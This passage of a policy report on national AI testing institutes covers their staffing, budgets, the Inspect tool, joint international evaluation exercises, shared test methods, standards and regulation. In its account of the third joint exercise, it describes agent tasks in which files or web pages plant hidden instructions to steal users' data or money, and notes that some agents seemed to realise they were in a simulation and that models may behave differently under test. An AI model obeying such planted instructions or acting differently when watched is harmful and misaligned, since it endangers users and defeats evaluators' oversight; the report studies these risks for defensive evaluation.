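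Judging the results takes far fewer people. Stein and colleagues estimate that it takes 3 to 20 people one month per model, so an institute that commissioned all the testing would need that many full-time specialists to judge one model a month. The specialists should still run some tests themselves, because without experience of getting the best performance out of a model, they will find it hard to tell when a contractor hasn't tried to.

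### Computing power

Computing power is the easiest part to get from outside, because an institute can rent it from a cloud company within days. In its full budget of $84 million for US CAISI, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, sets computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or less than $6 million. The Federation of American Scientists expects testing to need millions of dollars of computing a year, compared with tens or hundreds of millions to build an industry-scale model from scratch.

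Even so, 8% may be too little, because newer models need larger token limits before they show everything they can do.

Public supercomputers take longer. The British government announced Isambard-AI in September 2023, and it launched at the University of Bristol in July 2025. The AI Security Institute has priority access to a national computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, so it can draw on a large reserve of computing power without running the machines itself.

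An institute that tests AI developers shouldn't depend at all on credits for using their models, though some governments will be tempted to accept computing from them. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from UK AISI, will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Credits are a cheap way to start research on detecting biological threats, but they lose their value if the company cuts off access, as British officials had reason to fear in September. At a minimum, a testing institute needs enough money to rerun a sample of a contractor's tests with a generous computing limit.

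### Secure facilities

A secure facility has to keep secret questions from leaking and agents from escaping. Even UK AISI needed about two months to rebuild its defences after the July incident. A new institute would take longer because it would also need security clearances for its staff.

The quickest way to run classified tests is to use another agency's laboratory, as US CAISI does. This works at short notice only if some of the institute's own staff already have clearances. The institute needs at least a few cleared specialists, or it would have to take the other agency's conclusions on trust. Most testers don't need clearance, and the Federation of American Scientists expects that much of the work on model security can avoid classified information.

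### Inspect, a tool that one institute owns and others use

Institutes can share evaluation software more easily than staff or computing power. UK AISI released the first public version of its evaluation software, Inspect, in May 2024, six months after the institute was created, so a capable team can build such a tool in months.

Inspect handles the routine work common to most evaluations. A tester writes a task in three parts. The dataset contains the questions and, usually, the correct answers. The solver defines how each question is handled, which may be a single prompt or a long loop in which an agent uses tools. The scorer marks the result. The model is a separate setting, so a tester can run the same task on GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 without rewriting it. Inspect can also run an agent's commands inside a sandbox, and it logs the agent's messages and actions so that a second person can check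 how the agent got its score.

DSIT calls Inspect, its own product, an "international reference point" for AI evaluations, and outside testers do rely on it. In January 2026, for example, METR switched from its own software to Inspect for measuring how long a task AI can complete. But a fault in Inspect could now distort METR's and UK AISI's results in the same way, so agreement between the two is slightly weaker evidence than if each used its own software.

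If UK AISI stopped maintaining Inspect, users could carry on with the version they had, because the software's licence lets anyone copy and change it. Problems would build up over the following months as developers changed how their models connect to other software and people discovered security holes in the sandboxes. Users might then repair their copies in different ways and get scores that no longer matched. An institute with a complete copy and one engineer who understands the code could manage for some time, but without such an engineer it would soon be stuck. Another organisation could also take over the project. Relying on Inspect is much safer than relying on a developer for access, because UK AISI can't take back what it has already published.

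The Engineering Playbook of June 2026 extends the same approach to more of UK AISI's research software. Neither release gives other institutes the private questions and simulated networks that make British cyber tests hard to prepare for. Mythos Preview has already outgrown UK AISI's narrow cyber suite, which suggests that these tests need more upkeep than the Institute for Progress expects. It thinks a government can build its tests early, run them for many years without major changes and move the engineers to other work. An institute should probably plan instead to keep most of its test builders.

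### Research funding

An institute can start a grant programme within months, but the research it funds may take years to produce results. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* reported that UK AISI's Challenge Fund offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 each. That is enough for at least 25 projects. In February 2026 UK AISI announced 60 projects under its Alignment Project, and new partners had brought the total funding to £27 million.

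Partners' money lets an institute support more research than it could afford alone, but the institute can't call on that money in an emergency, and a partner may decline to fund a second round. An institute with no grant budget can still use published research if someone on its staff can tell a sound result from a weak one.

### Four designs and Australia's recent choice

**Britain** has built most of these capabilities in-house. DSIT (2025) put the institute's budget at £66 million in 2025/26, then planned £60 million a year until 2029/30 to maintain its current operations. Because of inflation, the institute would have had to do a little less each year on that flat budget. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million. If that were spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the budget would rise to about £100 million a year.

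Government reorganisations can still disrupt the institute. Computer Weekly reported that when ministers broke up DSIT, the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko warned that a new department would take 12 months to get going, or about three generations of frontier models. He asked for reassurance that UK AISI would keep its momentum. Moving to the Cabinet Office spares UK AISI from waiting for the new science and trade department, but it still has to change departments.

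**The United States** has a small centre that draws on larger agencies. Its current allocation from Congress is "up to" $10 million, out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, according to Federal Budget IQ. The Institute for Progress puts the total at about $15 million by including a loan from a government technology fund. Under its cost assumptions, $10 million would pay for about 22 people and $15 million for about 33.

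Almost everyone involved says the centre needs more resources. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that it "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. His bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding passed a House committee in June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) sets out a request to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year. The same request would cut funding for the laboratory programmes of NIST, the centre's parent agency, by about 14%.

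Relying on other agencies gives the centre access to biologists, intelligence and secure laboratories that it could never afford, but it also makes the centre easier for the White House to bypass. In June, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. He noted that a new executive order on AI security gave tasks to the Treasury and the National Security Agency. In October, CNA relayed a report that the Commerce Secretary had invited the same two officials six months earlier to help manage the centre. The centre has perhaps 20 or 30 staff, so the planned move of three senior people to the White House could remove much of its leadership. The same loss would be small for UK AISI.

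**Canada and India** work through universities and research bodies. The Canadian government launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. CIFAR, a Canadian research charity, runs the programme for independent researchers, while the National Research Council carries out projects the government chooses. India announced a "hub-and-spoke" institute in January 2025, with a central office coordinating work at universities and other research organisations.

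This design gives a country quick access to good researchers without having to match industry salaries. It is less suited to urgent testing, because professors choose much of their own work and have students to teach. A minister who needs a new model assessed within days can't easily get that from a grant programme, so the central office needs a few testers of its own.

**France** launched INESIA in January 2025 by grouping existing bodies instead of creating a new organisation. Its members are the national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI), the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory (LNE) and PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms. The arrangement gave France experienced staff and secure facilities from the first day, and no single budget cut can close the whole group. But each member has other duties, and its own managers set its priorities. If ANSSI's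 specialists are dealing with a cyber-attack on French hospitals, INESIA may have to wait for them.

**Australia** chose most recently, announcing its institute in November 2025 and committing A$29.9 million to it, roughly a quarter of what UK AISI spends in a year. The institute is a small team, and existing regulators continue to enforce their own laws. The funding can pay for a team that judges foreign results and tests some models itself, but not for an institute like UK AISI.

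| Institute | Budget | Staff | Who could interrupt its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66m in 2025/26; £60m a year planned, plus a further £120m | More than 100 technical staff | The finance ministry, or a reorganisation |
| US CAISI | $10m a year; $28m requested for 2027 | About 22–33 affordable at the Institute for Progress's rates | Partner agencies and the White House |
| Canadian institute | C$50m over five years | Mostly researchers at other bodies | Universities and research partners |
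| India's institute | No separate figure known | Mostly researchers at other bodies | Universities and research partners |
| INESIA | No separate figure known | Staff of its member agencies | Any member with more urgent work |
| Australian institute | A$29.9m committed | No figure known | Foreign institutes whose tests it uses |

These budgets cover different things, and the British figure includes research grants as well as testing. They are a fair guide to each government's ambition, but not to which institute gets the most for its money.

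The French design is probably the best first step for a country that is starting now and whose agencies already employ suitable people, because it is fast and cheap. Its weakness is that nobody works only on testing AI. A government could correct that by adding a permanent team about the size of Stein and colleagues' judging team.

### A national laboratory outside the civil service

The Federation of American Scientists wants the US Commerce Department to get around the limits on government pay by sponsoring a National AI Laboratory. The laboratory would be a federally funded research and development centre, which a university, company or non-profit runs for a government agency under a long-term agreement. The California Institute of Technology, for example, manages the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. Such a centre can pay more than the civil service and must work in the public interest,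 free of conflicts of interest.

The federation describes a prototype and a full laboratory. The prototype, with dozens of researchers and support staff, might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full laboratory, the federation gives the Software Engineering Institute as a comparison, with about 700 staff and $130 million a year. That probably understates the laboratory's cost, because it works out at about $186,000 per employee, little more than half of what the Institute for Progress expects a specialist at US CAISI to cost. At the Institute for Progress's rate, 700 people would cost $245 million before any extra pay to compete with industry.

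Setting up the laboratory would take 12 to 18 months from the first official notice. Commerce's existing cybersecurity centre took 17 months to go from its notice in April 2013 to a contract. By Tarassenko's measure, AI companies would release three or four generations of models in that time.

The federation acknowledges problems at similar centres. The Energy Department increased its oversight of its laboratories after concerns about how it managed them, which led to complaints of micromanagement. Critics have also said agencies renew agreements without properly considering alternatives and some centres drift beyond their original purpose. Other federally funded centres already work on AI, so Commerce would have to show that none of them could meet its needs.

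The legal requirement that the sponsoring agency have enough expertise to evaluate the laboratory's work is harder to meet. The federation would give this job to US CAISI, but the centre still lacks a permanent head, and the Associated Press reports that it has lost staff. If Commerce built the laboratory before the centre had that expertise, the laboratory could employ hundreds of good researchers while hardly anyone in government was able to evaluate their work. The laboratory would also need developers' permission to test closed models before release, as the centre does now.

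The proposal makes more sense as a second step. Congress could first fund the larger US CAISI in the budget request, which would give Commerce a team that could supervise the prototype. The federation sees the centre and the laboratory as complementary.

### What to test on a small budget

The Institute for Progress proposes a limited version of US CAISI, costing $26 million a year, in case the centre can't have the full $84 million. The centre would still run its main tests on new American and foreign models, checking for cyber-attack skills, an ability to help people with weapons of mass destruction, Chinese government propaganda and backdoors (hidden weaknesses or behaviours that somebody can trigger later). It would also write basic standards and meet outside partners twice a year. It would give up its hackathons and joint research with the Pentagon's research agency, and do little to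 guide the collection of intelligence on foreign AI.

Neither version of the centre spends much on testing general ability, because companies already do that well. This is sensible, since school-style exams in mathematics or coding have low criticality and many organisations publish the scores.

Most institutes have far less than $26 million, so they have to cut further. They could start with the risks that nobody abroad is likely to test for them, such as whether a model's safeguards work in the national language or whether it can attack software that only their own hospitals use. Open-weight models are the natural ones to test first. For everything else, they could rerun a small part of a larger institute's published tests. Matching scores would give them some reason to trust the rest, and if the scores differ, their engineers would know what to ask about.

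## Agreeing test methods among national institutes

When a small institute reruns a larger one's test and gets a different score, one of them may have made a mistake, or both may have done competent work with different settings. Institutes have been trying since 2024 to agree on those settings, first through joint tests and then through written guidance. A government can only coordinate this work, because its scores are comparable with other countries' only if those countries measure the same way.

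### Why competent testers get different scores

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token from a list of scored candidates. *Temperature* controls how random the choice is. The software divides every score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities, so a lower temperature makes the top candidate more likely. If there are only two candidates and their scores differ by one point, the model picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. In a long task, one different choice near the start can lead an agent to try a completely different approach.

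*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first guidance from the Network (NAAIMES), warns that answers can vary even at a temperature of zero because of how the company hosting the model groups its customers' requests.

Testers also have to decide how many attempts to allow and how to combine the results. If a model succeeds at a task 40% of the time, its average score is 40%. It will pass more than 99% of the time if one success in ten attempts is enough, but only 17% of the time if it needs at least six. The average helps customers judge how reliable a product is, but the one-success rule is better for assessing the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

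A higher token limit, a clearer prompt or an extra tool can also raise a score. The hosting company matters too, because two companies may offer the same open-weight model with different limits on how much text it can handle. One may also run a compressed version that uses less computing power but performs worse.

Scoring is hardest to agree on when a question has no single correct answer. Many testers use a second model to grade the answers, and different grading models may score the same answer differently even with the same instructions. Testers also need a rule for scoring refusals, because a refusal is a failure in a test of ability but may be the right answer in a test of safeguards.

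NAAIMES recommends that testers always score answers in the same way, but it allows them to vary how they obtain the answers. To find out what a model can do at its best, testers should look for the prompt and settings that suit it, because a badly chosen prompt is a poor test of its ability. This is sensible, but scores will still depend partly on each institute's engineers, because two institutes that follow the advice may get different results if one finds a better prompt.

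### The third joint exercise

The British and American institutes began by testing individual models together, and in late 2024 they published joint results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for OpenAI's o1. The Network ran its own joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) is the report on the multilingual exercise, with chapters on nine languages from Cantonese to Telugu.

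In July 2025 the Network published a third exercise, on agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The United States is not listed as a participant in this exercise or the multilingual one, although the cyber testers in the agent exercise used US CAISI's version of a public benchmark.

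Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It ran the main tests on its own software, Moonshot, and wrote instructions for the people marking the results. France and Kenya contributed tasks, including ten from Kenya on frauds such as phishing and impersonation. The institutes translated everything from English into eight languages, and each marked the results in one to three languages. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's marking of the English results. Each language had 156 tasks, for a total of 1,404, which UK AISI gives as about 1,500.

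Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal the user's data or money. The agent passed if it did the job and didn't obey the hidden instruction. A third group consisted of innocent requests that were easy to handle unsafely, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password. All the tools were simulated, so no agent could send real money or email.

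Seah and colleagues did not name the models. Model A, a large closed one, passed 46% of the tasks on average, from about 33% in its weakest language to 57% in its strongest. Model B, a smaller open-weight model, averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. The best rates in the earlier exercise on conversations reached about 99%. That exercise used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but such a large gap suggests that safe behaviour is harder to achieve in agents than in chatbots.

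Model A passed 46% of the tasks, but it didn't necessarily do something harmful in the other 54%, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or couldn't work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. An agent could also pass because it was too clumsy to follow a hidden instruction. The Canadian testers suspected that this had happened in Farsi, because both models resisted hidden instructions better than in English but also failed to operate the tools more often. The testers therefore expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

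The sample was also small. Singapore ran each model once in each language on 156 tasks, so a score of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Many of the differences between languages may therefore be due to chance. Others may come from translation errors, since a tool could break if a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool's code. Seah and colleagues rightly gave more weight to patterns of behaviour than to exact figures.

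Even the finished report contains two English pass rates for Model A, 57.1% in the Canadian chapter and 60% in the French one, and neither chapter explains the difference. The French team may have left out tasks that nobody could mark as a pass or a fail. If so, the two institutes got different scores from the same model, run and marking because they divided by different totals.

#### Model judges against human annotators

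The exercise also tested whether models could replace human annotators. Two models judged every run, and the organisers compared their judgements with the annotators'. Model C's judgements differed from the annotators' in 23% of cases on average, and Model D's in 28%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

The judges were too lenient in most languages. For example, when a user asked an agent to transfer money out of stolen accounts, the judges treated the request as innocent. If an agent started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, human annotators failed it for going along with the request, but some judges passed it because it hadn't finished the task. An institute that used Model C instead of human annotators could have reported a pass rate as much as 23 points too high, if all of the judge's errors had been lenient. But both judges were stricter than the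 humans in Mandarin, so an institute can't correct for leniency by subtracting a fixed amount.

Human verdicts aren't perfect either. Annotators sometimes disagreed about whether the same behaviour was harmful, and some were more willing than others to say they couldn't judge a case. Human verdicts are still the best available reference. Sharing the marking gave each participant far more coverage than it could have managed alone.

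#### What the cyber tests found about settings

UK AISI led the cyber work and ran the tests with the EU AI Office and Australia, using Inspect. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results. The testers gave two open models, E and F, 40 professional-level capture-the-flag challenges from Cybench and 79 easier ones from InterCode. They started from a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, then changed one setting at a time.

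| Setting | What the testers tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Five values from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high temperatures; Model F changed little |
| Attempts | Up to ten per task | Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, then levelled off |
| Token limit | 2.5 million and 5 million, plus simulated lower limits | Almost no gain beyond 1 million |
| Prompt | Two alternatives that asked for more reasoning | No significant effect |
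| Tools | Removing the Python tool or the command-line tools | A slight fall in scores and a large rise in token use |

The choice of benchmark mattered much more than any setting. In one group of runs, Model E averaged 67.5% on InterCode and 10.5% on Cybench. If two institutes both reported a "cyber score" for Model E without naming the benchmark, their figures could differ by more than those of a weak model and a strong one.

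Settings can also affect each other. When the testers removed the Python tool on InterCode, the agents usually found a way round the problem, but Model E used 13 times as many tokens and Model F 120 times as many. With a tight token limit, removing the tool might have lowered their scores considerably. The finding that tools had little effect therefore holds only for tests with a generous token limit.

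The token result no longer holds as a general rule, because newer models were still improving at 100 million tokens on The Last Ones. Seah and colleagues anticipated this and advised testers to find the point of diminishing returns for a comparable model before choosing a token limit.

Their report also contradicts itself on temperature. In the detailed analysis, Model E's performance fell as temperature rose, but the list of key findings attributes the fall to Model F. UK AISI repeated the second version in its summary. The detailed analysis is more convincing because it includes the measurements and a plausible explanation. Model F's other settings limited it to the more likely tokens, which probably made temperature matter less. A tester who read only the summary could have adjusted the wrong model.

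Some failures came from faults in the tests. The instructions for one InterCode task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. These figures cover only InterCode, and the faults may not have caused every failure, since the agents could often have solved the task another way. But the figures are high enough that an institute should check its test environment before concluding that a model lacks a skill.

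Seah and colleagues acknowledge that two open models can't represent the whole market, that the margins of error remained wide even after ten attempts, and that they had time to try only two changes each to the prompts and tools. They also used a model to look for patterns in the agents' records, and it will have missed some and wrongly reported others. These limits weaken the conclusions about particular settings, but they matter less for the exercise's main purpose of finding out what can go wrong when several institutes test agents together.

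### From safety institutes to a measurement network

In autumn 2025, members disagreed about what to call the Network. The American and British institutes had both dropped "Safety" from their names. At a meeting that season, the US proposed replacing the word with "Standards" and the UK proposed "Security", while Japan, Singapore and South Korea wanted to keep it, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*. In December, members adopted a name in San Diego that contains none of the three words.

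CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* presents the change as a longer-term commitment to rigorous, comparable methods. That is partly right, since the joint exercises had already concentrated on methods. The new purpose also made it easier for governments with different views on regulation to keep working together, because they can agree on how to calculate a margin of error without agreeing on whether a model is too dangerous to sell.

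In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Testers should:

- decide what they want to find out before they start
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test
- choose settings that match their purpose
- check the quality of the results, for instance by reading records of what the model did
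- describe each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- report uncertainty and design tests that reflect real use
- consider different languages and cultures

These points are uncontroversial, and a good research team would follow most of them anyway. Members may disagree more about the five questions they left open: whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, what testers should do first when money is short, how much they should disclose, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a complete AI product instead of just the model inside it.

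The US described the same work in more national terms. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that US CAISI took part to promote practices that encourage innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that the agreement reflected many of the centre's own projects. Other members can accept a sound American method without sharing these aims.

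### The first guidance

The Network completed its first guidance document in time for its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. It is for third-party evaluators, many of whom work for companies or governments, and covers tests in which software or another model marks the answers. The guidance assumes that evaluators will use an existing benchmark, and explains how to choose one, find good settings, run the test and look for faults.

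If testers try many prompts on the same questions and report the best score, they may have found a prompt that happens to suit those questions. To avoid this, NAAIMES recommends dividing the questions into three separate groups. Testers explore the model's behaviour on two to five questions, adjust settings such as the prompt on 70–80% of the set, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

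A 20–30% subset works well for large benchmarks but not for small ones. On Cybench, it would contain only 8 to 12 tasks, so a single task could change the final score by 8 to 12 percentage points. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of questions matters more.

The guidance also tells evaluators to keep complete logs of the tested model and of any model used to judge it, and to record the exact version, provider and settings. They should check a sample of the judge's verdicts against human ones, which the third exercise had shown to be necessary. To catch faults in how a provider runs a model, they should compare early results with scores published by the developer or others. This check is practical, but an evaluator who investigates only when a score differs from the developer's may miss errors that the two share.

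A government that commissions testing could put much of this guidance into a contract. The guidance would help much less with the most dangerous capabilities, because NAAIMES leaves out tests of agents and safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful, and the interpretation of results. The Network plans to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Until it finishes that work, institutes have no joint guidance for tests like The Last Ones, where settings matter at least as much.

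### What evaluators should keep back

Repeating a test requires details that may be dangerous to publish. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, one of several posts by members on the open questions, recommends openness by default, with three exceptions.

The first exception is questions that contain dangerous information, such as how to make a weapon. The evaluator can instead describe how experts wrote and checked the questions, and perhaps publish some harmless invented examples. Evaluators should also withhold methods for getting round a model's safeguards, since publishing them would give attackers instructions. Finally, they should withhold part of any test set so that developers can't train on all the answers. The Canadian AI Safety Institute thinks withholding part of a test set substantially reduces this risk only if the withheld share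 is large, because a developer could use the published questions to generate many similar ones.

The right amount of detail also depends on the audience. A developer may need a full account of a weakness to fix it, while the public needs to know only that it exists and how serious it is. The Canadian AI Safety Institute lists members of the Network among the trusted bodies that could receive methods for defeating safeguards.

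But membership doesn't guarantee that a government will share everything with every other member. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, stresses that the factors behind these decisions change over time and that governments should keep monitoring them. In September 2026, for example, the White House asked developers to keep their new models from UK AISI. A British official who had sent test details to Washington in August might have been more cautious after that request.

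### How a shared method becomes a formal standard

The Network's guidance is not an official international standard. The main bodies that write such standards for AI are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two private organisations with a joint subcommittee on AI. Members propose a topic, and national delegations with equal votes then work towards a consensus. The resulting standard is voluntary, but a government can make it binding by citing it in law.

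*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) compares three ways institutes could take part. The table shows Fort's ratings.

| Who writes the standard | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes from the countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
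| The US and China, possibly with those countries | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| ISO and IEC, with institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting how models work |

These ratings are Fort's judgements, but the reasons behind them are convincing. A small group of similar countries can agree quickly, though countries outside it may reject the result. ISO and IEC include many more countries, but they usually revise a standard only every five years. Each country has just one representative body in ISO, so an institute would normally have to advise its national standards organisation or get one of its experts nominated to a working group.

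Fort thinks governments can use both routes. The institutes could write a standard among themselves and later submit it to ISO and IEC. The Network's members have taken the first step for test methods by agreeing on how evaluators should obtain a score. They haven't done so for her example, safety thresholds, which would define what score makes a model too dangerous to release. She assumed that the participating countries would have similar values and attitudes to risk, which is less certain now that the US treats some foreign regulation as a threat to its industry.

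American drafts strongly influence this process. US CAISI released a guide to automated benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, for public comment early in 2026. By July the Network had based its own guidance on that draft and referred evaluators to the draft for more detail. A country that writes a good first draft quickly can therefore shape what the others agree to. Smaller institutes save a lot of work by starting from such a draft, but they need staff who can notice when an American assumption doesn't suit them.

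NIST also prepares "zero drafts", early versions of standards that are as complete as possible before they enter the private standards process. It has assigned one of the six groups in its renamed AI consortium to draft a standard on how to test whether an AI system meets its requirements. Starting with a full text could save the standards bodies time. However, FedScoop reported that NIST chooses new consortium members on a first-come, first-served basis, which does little to ensure that a draft reflects more than the interests of the companies that applied first.

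Shared methods already matter for regulation in Europe. NAAIMES notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results hold outside the test. An agreed method would give a developer and the EU AI Office less room to dispute what those requirements mean.

### Accepting another country's results

National measurement institutes dealt with a similar problem in 1999. Governments needed to know whether a kilogram measured in one country matched one measured in another, so that exporters wouldn't have to recalibrate their instruments at every border. The institutes, including NIST, signed a mutual recognition arrangement under the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM).

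The arrangement depends on comparisons. Several institutes measure the same object, often by sending it from one laboratory to the next, and the organisers calculate a reference value. If an institute's result is *x* and the reference value is *r*, its deviation is:

*d* = *x* − *r*

The organisers publish *d* with its uncertainty, *U*, usually at a confidence level of about 95%. The institute's result is consistent with the reference value if the size of *d* is no greater than *U*. Experts from other institutes also review its methods and quality controls. A public database then lists the measurements for which the other signatories recognise its certificates.

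Institutes could do something similar with an open-weight model, since every laboratory can have an identical copy of the weights. Each would run the same benchmark many times on its own equipment. Suppose one institute measured a score of 62% when the reference value was 55%. If the uncertainty of that 7-point difference was 8 points, the result would be consistent with the reference value, but if it was 5 points, the institute would have to look for a fault in its settings or scoring.

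The third joint exercise was only a partial step towards this. Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests for everyone, so the results compare models and languages, not institutes. In the cyber work, participants ran the same baseline tests to make sure their set-ups were consistent, but the published analysis focuses on models and settings. In another round, participants could publish each institute's deviation on one fixed test. This would take few resources and give a government much better evidence on which partners' figures it can trust.

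No government is publicly known to formally accept another's AI evaluation as its own. Agreements between institutes mostly cover shared resources. In the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*, the two countries committed to share expertise and computing power and to exchange staff. ISED's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* adds regular exchanges of information on standards. A government can do all of this and still repeat every important test itself. Some governments rely on foreign results informally, as Japan planned to in 2024, but they can stop at any time, and nobody has defined which results are good enough.

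National institutes will find it harder to recognise each other's AI test results than each other's measurements of weight. Unlike a kilogram, an AI system may behave differently when it is being tested, and some agents in the third exercise appeared to realise that they were in a simulation. The most important tests may also be secret, in which case other institutes couldn't inspect them. And a government is unlikely to accept a foreign institute's judgement about its own national security, even if it trusts the measurement.

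That last problem is manageable if countries recognise each other's test scores but each government makes its own decisions about them. Canada could accept Singapore's figure for how often a model refuses dangerous requests in Hindi, then decide for itself whether that is often enough. Institutes could reasonably start with multilingual benchmarks like this one.

Any certificate would have to name the exact version of the model and expire when the developer changed it. Otherwise, a partner that had accepted UK AISI's first result for Mythos Preview would have kept using that result after the newer checkpoint arrived.

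## Advising ministers, writing rules and checking compliance

Even if Canada accepts Singapore's figure for how often a model refuses dangerous requests, a Canadian minister still has to decide what to do about it. Before a test result can lead to a penalty, an institute has to report it, a ministry or legislature has to set a rule, someone has to check whether developers follow the rule, and a regulator or court has to punish those that don't. The British and American institutes only report test results. The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, also checks compliance, and the Commission can impose fines.

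### From a test result to a penalty

Suppose a test before launch shows that a model can take over a small, weakly defended network, as UK AISI found with Mythos Preview.

UK AISI would tell the developer, ministers and the NCSC. The NCSC could warn organisations to improve their defences, and a minister could ask the developer to delay the launch. But Parliament has not limited what a model may be able to do, so there is no limit to check the developer against and no fine for going ahead. Existing regulators could step in later if a bank or hospital used the model in a way that broke its sector's rules.

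US CAISI would report a worrying test result to the developer and the security agencies. Congress has set no danger threshold, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that all three states require developers to assess catastrophic risks, publish how they manage them and report serious incidents. Each state's attorney general enforces its law. In Illinois, at least, developers define their own danger thresholds, so a company could launch a model after a worrying test without breaking the law.

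The federal government can also use laws written for other purposes. In June 2026 it used export restrictions to keep two Anthropic models from foreign users, but these didn't limit use by Americans. In November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its AI cases. The task force's targets include foreign agents, international criminal organisations and companies engaged in fraud, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Prosecutors can pursue someone who misuses a model, but they can't enforce a safety test that no federal law requires.

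Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September that would create such a regulator. Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that the bill proposes a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation lasting 30 days could therefore cost a company $7.5 million.

In the EU, the AI Office could ask for the developer's documents and then test the model. The Commission could restrict the model's sale or fine the developer if it had broken the AI Act.

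| Step | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the result | UK AISI | US CAISI, with other agencies | EU AI Office |
| Set the rule | Parliament (none yet for frontier models) | Congress (none yet for frontier models); three states have laws | EU legislators, through the AI Act |
| Check compliance | Nobody, except under existing sector rules | State officials, and private auditors in Illinois from 2028 | EU AI Office |
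| Penalise | Nobody, except under existing sector rules | State attorneys general | European Commission |

### The case for keeping testers and regulators apart

At a Washington think tank event in July 2024, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, explained why it was not a regulator (CSIS, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, 2024). She said the institute had to be nimble because frontier models were so new and changed so quickly. Other agencies already had authority over particular uses of AI, such as lending and hiring decisions, so her staff could concentrate on the underlying models. She also thought companies had their own reason to cooperate, because an accident could hold back innovation. All the leading developers had committed to work with the institute on tests.

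Developers probably share more with testers who can't punish them. A company that hands over an unreleased model without its safeguards is letting testers look for faults. If the same agency could then fine the company over the findings, the company's lawyers would want to control what the testers saw. The law firm Cooley warns developers that reports from the new audits in Illinois could become "roadmaps for regulators" or evidence in court, and recommends that they review how legal privilege applies to the audit process.

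Separation also lets testers spend their time on testing. A regulator has to give companies a chance to respond, keep records that will hold up on appeal, and treat similar cases alike. These are good protections for the companies, but preparing evidence for hearings takes engineers away from testing. Guidance is also easier to revise than law. Kelly's institute had just published draft advice on preventing misuse, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices, and she expected to keep updating such documents quickly.

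The American experience gives little support to the hope, held by supporters of separation, that findings will be less political if no penalty depends on them. US CAISI has never had regulatory powers, yet the White House has reportedly become more involved in its work, and the centre stopped publishing research. In October 2026, the White House's new AI task force turned to the President's science advisers, rather than US CAISI, for a report on AI risks (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, all subjects that US CAISI knows well, and the centre may still contribute. Its lack of regulatory power clearly didn't protect it from political pressure, which depends more on who appoints the director, who controls the budget and who can stop publication.

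### The case for joining them

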